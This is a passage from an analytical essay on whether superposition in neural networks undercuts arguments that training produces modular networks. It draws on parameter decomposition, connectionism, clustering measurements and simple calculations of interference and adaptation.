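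This stability makes it unlikely that the method cuts the network into as many pieces as it can. But before treating the method's success as evidence of modularity, we would need to know that it fails on networks with no separable mechanisms, and the stability doesn't show this. The result also depends on the weight of the penalties. In the toy network with 100 inputs, a stronger penalty split the shared output mechanism into roughly one piece per input, although the developers have since attributed this to a mathematical error in the method.

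Shi and colleagues report that Olah and others raise a more basic doubt about whether mechanisms combine by simple addition in the weights at all. No one has also tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a network where both are known.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Shi and colleagues put the largest demonstrations at about 10⁸ parameters, 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the language models for which large public collections of sparse autoencoders exist. One possible way to reduce the resources needed is to decompose only the parts of a model that a particular task uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), do this by adding one large component that handles everything else. They extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that styles web pages, from a small language model.

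Mechanisms that are always in use may be a harder case for the method than larger models, because it identifies mechanisms by the inputs that don't need them. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, someone defending the method accepted that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them, but expected the problem to become much more manageable once the circuits were idle some of the time. A goal that influenced nearly every prediction would rarely be idle, unlike a mechanism for closing brackets.

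## Which selection predictions does superposition contradict?

The argument from superposition looks short, but it needs several premises:

1. Selection arguments predict that trained networks are modular.
2. Trained networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions.
3. In such a network, different features and mechanisms share neurons and weights.
4. A network whose features and mechanisms share neurons and weights is not modular.
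5. Therefore trained networks are not modular, and the selection arguments are wrong.

This argument is a reconstruction rather than a quotation from a critic, but some published arguments come close to it. Saha and colleagues describe a "widespread view" that networks lack modular organisation if single neurons contribute to several functions. They reject this view because a computation can be modular even when individual neurons are unspecialised. They do not discuss selection arguments.

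*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) makes an older, related argument that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs in the everyday sense. We ordinarily think a person can gain or lose a single belief, for example by forgetting where the car keys are and forgetting nothing else. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur". They argued that no part of the network stood for any one statement, because every weight helped to encode many of them. A second network, trained on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places.

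*The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* calls this kind of storage "superposed". It uses the word more broadly than current research does, requiring only that patterns share weights, not that features outnumber dimensions. It still makes the same inference, that shared storage implies there are no separate parts.

Comparing the two networks gives weak evidence for that inference, because networks trained on identical statements from different random starting weights would also differ in many places. A better test is whether someone could add the new fact to the first network without disturbing the old ones, and this is easy. The input for "fish have eggs" has seven ones and nine zeros. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 from each of those seven inputs, −1 from each of the other nine, and a bias of −6 outputs 1 for this statement and 0 for every other pattern of ones and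 zeros. A strong connection from this neuron to the output adds the new fact and changes no other answer. Comparing separately trained networks therefore can't settle the question, though this example doesn't show that anyone could remove one of the original 16 facts.

The third premise also needs care, because sharing neurons is different from sharing weights. If features outnumber neurons, some features must share a neuron. But in the pentagon network, each incoming weight connects one feature to one neuron, so the features share the two neurons but none of the incoming weights. In the hand-built network of many small circuits, the average neuron served 20 circuits, while the average weight served 0.1. Shared neurons also don't imply superposition, since *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways in which neurons can respond to several things without it.

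### One meaning at a time

The fourth premise is the most problematic because its truth depends on what "modular" means. The word has three possible meanings here. Each meaning, used consistently, gives a different argument, and each argument needs an extra premise.

If "modular" means that the weight graph has clusters, the critic must also claim that features share neurons across groups, however the neurons are divided. Otherwise features could share neurons within each cluster and leave the clusters intact. The critic could check that claim by examining the weights, but anyone who has the weights can measure the clusters directly, so superposition adds nothing to the argument.

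If it means representational independence, the argument needs the extra premise that the variables in the prediction are the same as the features in superposition. The argument then works, because a layer with *m* neurons can't give more than *m* features their own neurons, or even directions that are all at right angles to each other. But the premise is often doubtful. Thousands of minor features could share most of a layer while ten important variables each had a neuron. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast between layers, with many features in superposition in early layers and some dedicated neurons for high-level features in middle ones.

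If "modular" means causally separable, the critic has to add that interference is large enough to matter. A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a mechanism reads one feature from a layer with *m* dimensions while *k* other features are active, each with a value of 1. If the directions are random, each of the others typically shifts the reading by about 1/√*m*, up or down. The shifts partly cancel, so the typical total is

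error ≈ √(*k*/*m*)

This exceeds a tolerance *ε* only if *k* is greater than *ε*²*m*. With 4,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 10 per cent, more than 40 other features would have to be active at once. The limit is stricter if every reading has to be correct, and deleting something can do more harm than misreading it. Still, the critic needs numbers like these from a trained network, because they can't be inferred from the fact that mechanisms share neurons.

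### Clusters

The verdicts differ from one prediction to the next.

| Prediction | Does superposition contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Clusters of neurons in ordinarily trained networks | No, though direct measurements show that the clusters are weak |
| Clusters under a connection cost | No |
| A separate neuron for each factor | Yes, for a layer in superposition, but the theorem behind it stands |
| Mechanisms that people can change one at a time | Only if interference is large |
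| Faster adaptation after a modular change | Possibly for mutation, much less for gradient descent |
| A goal that sits in one place | No, but selection arguments don't establish it either |

Most selection arguments make no prediction about clusters in ordinary training, where the goal is fixed and there is no penalty on the number or length of connections. The main exception is the 2022 group's suggestion that large networks become modular because an optimiser can't manage so many interactions. The best evidence against strong clusters is that, in the clusters Filan and colleagues found, about two thirds of the weight led to other clusters. Superposition makes this less surprising, since features spread over many neurons need connections to all of them, but the result doesn't depend on it.

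Clusters and superposition can occur together under a connection cost, which penalizes each connection a network uses. If fur lies along the first neuron's axis in the pentagon network, it needs one incoming connection and the other four features need two each. That makes nine incoming connections, and the outgoing connections mirror them, for a total of 18. If the network instead drops one feature and stores the other four as two opposite pairs, one pair on each neuron, it needs only eight connections in total. The pentagon is better only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty for its ten extra connections. Otherwise the pairs are better, and they form two separate clusters even though each neuron stores two features in superposition.

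Work on weight-sparse language models gives a better reason for doubt about large networks. The circuits in these models had few internal connections and many to the rest of the network, although training capped the number of connections instead of penalizing them.

### A false prediction and a true theorem

Superposition contradicts the prediction that every factor has its own neuron. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the prediction is false for that layer. This doesn't refute the theorem by Dorrell and colleagues, which applies only when neurons outnumber sources. A network that met all the theorem's conditions, but whose most efficient code still mixed the sources, would refute it and show that the proof contains an error.

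The theorem gives exact conditions, so if a network has mixed neurons, at least one condition fails there. Having too few neurons is only one possible reason. Dorrell and colleagues compare their nonnegative activations to ReLUs, and their energy cost on weights to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. But in their model, only the energy cost of activity pushes variables into separate neurons, and ordinary training usually has no such penalty. Even a layer with plenty of neurons could therefore mix its variables without contradicting the theorem.

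The critic can fairly conclude that we can learn little about language models from the theorem, which seriously limits its use for predicting their structure.

### Changed weights and searched dimensions

To contradict the prediction that people can change mechanisms one at a time, superposition would have to make the side effects intolerable. In the hand-built network, they are tolerable as long as few circuits are active. In the small language model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, random removals did modest damage, but carefully chosen ones destroyed the output. Even severe damage wouldn't necessarily be due to superposition. One mechanism may need another's result, as block B needs the switch in block A, and this can happen without superposition.

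The prediction of faster adaptation depends on how an optimiser searches for a change. An optimiser can change many more weights than the number of dimensions it has to search, so a mechanism that shares neurons does not necessarily require a larger search, even though it may involve many weights.

In the hand-built example, each of a circuit's 16 weights per layer corresponds to 25 weights in the large network, which connect the five copies of one neuron to the five copies of another. Changing all of a circuit's weights in one layer therefore means changing 400 weights in the large network. But the 25 weights that correspond to a single circuit weight should all change by the same amount, so the search has only 16 dimensions.

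Mutation that changes one weight at a time can't easily use this. Suppose the new goal requires raising one circuit weight by *δ*. The clean way is to raise all 25 corresponding weights by *δ*/5, so that a circuit sharing one of the five receiving neurons gets a fifth of the change. A single mutation would have to be 5*δ* to have the same effect, and it would put the whole change on one receiving neuron. The 19 or so other circuits that use this neuron would get the change at full strength, five times as much interference. Avoiding the extra interference takes at least five coordinated mutations, and each alone might bring too little benefit for selection to keep it.

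Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, in proportion to their effect on the error. A short calculation with the construction's formulas, which is not a published result, shows what this means for circuit *u*. On an input where only *u* is active, and ignoring noise, one step changes the weights of the last layer by

Δ*W* = −*η* *E_u* (*g* *a*ᵀ) *U_u*

Here *η* is the step size, *a* lists the circuit's activations in the previous layer, and *g* is the error signal at its own neurons. As before, *U_u* averages the copies and *E_u* makes new ones. The expression in brackets is exactly the update that gradient descent would make to the small circuit if it were a separate network. So gradient descent changes the right block of weights in the right proportions, although nothing in the procedure specifies where the copies are. This holds approximately in earlier layers.

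Plain gradient descent follows the same path however we rotate the axes of weight space, so its speed doesn't depend on whether a mechanism lines up with individual weights. Adam, a widely used variant, does depend on the choice of axes because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It can turn a tiny stray gradient on an unrelated weight into a sizeable change.

Gradient descent may also gain less from a modular change than the 2022 group guessed. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, the number of steps it needs depends on the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature, not directly on the number of dimensions. Searching fewer dimensions helps only if it lowers this ratio or avoids damage that later steps would have to repair.

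Superposition therefore gives more reason to doubt this prediction under mutation than under gradient descent. The evidence for faster adaptation comes from Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, which changed by mutation and had at most fourteen hidden neurons. It doesn't show how a large network in superposition would adapt under gradient descent.

### A goal in one place

No selection experiment or theorem has shown that an AI system's goal would be a separate part. People infer this from the general idea that whatever changes separately in the environment should become separate in the system. The claim is also ambiguous, because the separate part could be a cluster of neurons, a direction in activation space or a set of weights.

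Superposition is a fairly weak reason to expect a goal to share its direction with other features, because sharing is most useful for features that are rarely active. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes a result by Scherlis and colleagues in which the most important features get their own dimensions, while less important ones share dimensions or are not represented. A goal that affected nearly every output would be important and almost always active. If the network represented it as a single feature, it would be a good candidate for its own direction.

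Other problems are more serious. A system may have no single variable for its goal, only many narrow habits that together look like one. Even if it has such a variable, many mechanisms may depend on it, so replacing it could disrupt them all.

The 2022 group imagined finding a separate goal in a system of modest ability, freezing the goal's weights, and then training the rest of the system to become far more capable. Shared weights would make this harder, because freezing them would also restrict other mechanisms. But the plan would be risky even if no weights were shared. Frozen weights always compute the same function of their inputs, but further training can change what those inputs mean, or build a new goal elsewhere and bypass the old one. The plan therefore required a training process that always favoured continuing to use the frozen part, and the group had not worked out how to ensure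 this.

### Two defences of the objection

Kashtan and Alon, and Clune and colleagues, reported clusters, so an objection about structure addresses their claims, and their defenders can't switch to causal separability whenever clusters fail to appear. But these claims are about networks that evolved under changing goals or a connection cost. To contradict them, a critic would have to show that such networks lack clusters, and finding superposition in a language model trained under neither condition doesn't show this.

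The 2022 group suspected that selection acts on how information flows between parts, and that clusters in the wiring only tend to accompany this. If they are right, the absence of clusters does not contradict their main idea, but the experiments that did find clusters are also weaker evidence for it.

The other defence is that modules that share neurons are not really modules. Saha and colleagues point out that separate neurons reduce wiring, because other circuits need to connect only to the relevant neurons, and that local damage can then spare unrelated functions. The second advantage matters to a biologist who studies strokes. In an artificial network, where a neuron's location has no physical importance, the main practical benefit of a module is that people can read or change one computation by itself. A known linear transformation can make this possible even if every neuron takes part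 in several computations.

Psychologists have also defined modules without reference to location. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* divides a mental process into parts that can change separately. The evidence that parts A and B are separate is that one factor affects A but not B, and another affects B but not A.

Ramsey and colleagues discussed a similar objection to their argument. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. They conceded that finding such a hidden arrangement in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that such an arrangement was likely. Parameter decomposition now provides this kind of evidence for toy networks such as the pentagon, but only partial evidence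 for language models.

The complaint about names would be justified if calling something a module had no testable consequences. With enough freedom to choose coordinates, we can make many layers look tidy. Saha and colleagues guard against this with an index based on ablation:

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger side effect)

Suppose removing subspace A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing subspace B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 15 on task A. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger side effect, or 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. It is 0 if removing a supposed module harms the other task as much as its own. By this test, the groups of neurons in the tanh networks did not function as modules, but the subspaces that cut across those neurons did.

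### The opposite mistake

Supporters of the selection arguments can make a similar mistake in the other direction, by concluding that changing goals produced the separable mechanisms found in a network. Even if changing goals favour such mechanisms, finding them is weak evidence for this conclusion if they were likely to appear anyway. Suppose separable mechanisms appear with probability 0.9 when goals vary during training and 0.8 when they don't. Finding them then multiplies the odds in favour of varied goals by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence.

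The probability of finding modularity without varied goals could well be high, because sparse use alone may be enough to produce it. If most circuits are idle on any given input, they interfere little with one another, however the network was trained. The search methods also add a bias, because parameter decomposition looks for components that most inputs don't need.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks together, with an input that identified the current task, so the overall goal never changed. Ablation still separated two of the tasks. Training on the same tasks produced separable groups of neurons with the softplus activation function but not with tanh.

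How training penalises errors can matter just as much. In the toy task with 100 functions and 50 neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the power to which the loss raises each error. Every power they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, apparently led the network to share neurons among the functions, and only the usual power of 2 did not. The functions stayed the same, so variation in goals can't explain the difference.

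A reader of the 2022 group's posts suggested that noise might also favour modules, because modular solutions tolerate disturbance better. The group had related theories that the loss rises more slowly when the weights of a modular solution change, but had not yet tested them.

Varied goals and sparse use are different explanations, though one could object that they are almost the same for a language model, whose goals seem to vary because it has to predict recipes, computer code and poems. In the retina experiments, the weights have to change when the goal does. If only the inputs vary, the same weights can handle every case as long as the network detects which case it faces. Another reader gave the example of a short-lived soil organism that may be born in summer or winter. It could evolve a sensor for the season, and its design would then not have to adapt again each time.

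Finding a representation that resembles a theoretical design doesn't help much either. Shi and colleagues caution that decoding a function from a network's activations doesn't establish that later layers use it, or that training found the mechanism described in a formal construction.

If mechanisms are separable because each input uses few of them, they may stop being separable on new inputs. Suppose a network works properly with up to four active circuits, and each input activates two on average, with each circuit activating independently. About 5 per cent of inputs then activate five or more. If new inputs activate four on average, the share rises to 37 per cent. An edit that caused no trouble on the training inputs could therefore fail often on the new ones, even with the same weights.

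Deliberately misleading inputs are a harder test because someone can choose them to activate the worst combination of features. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, training on them should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to transmit its features without interference. Training on misleading inputs reduced the number of features when the task was demanding for the network's size, but could increase it when the task was simple. Developers therefore can't rely on this training to make features share neurons less.
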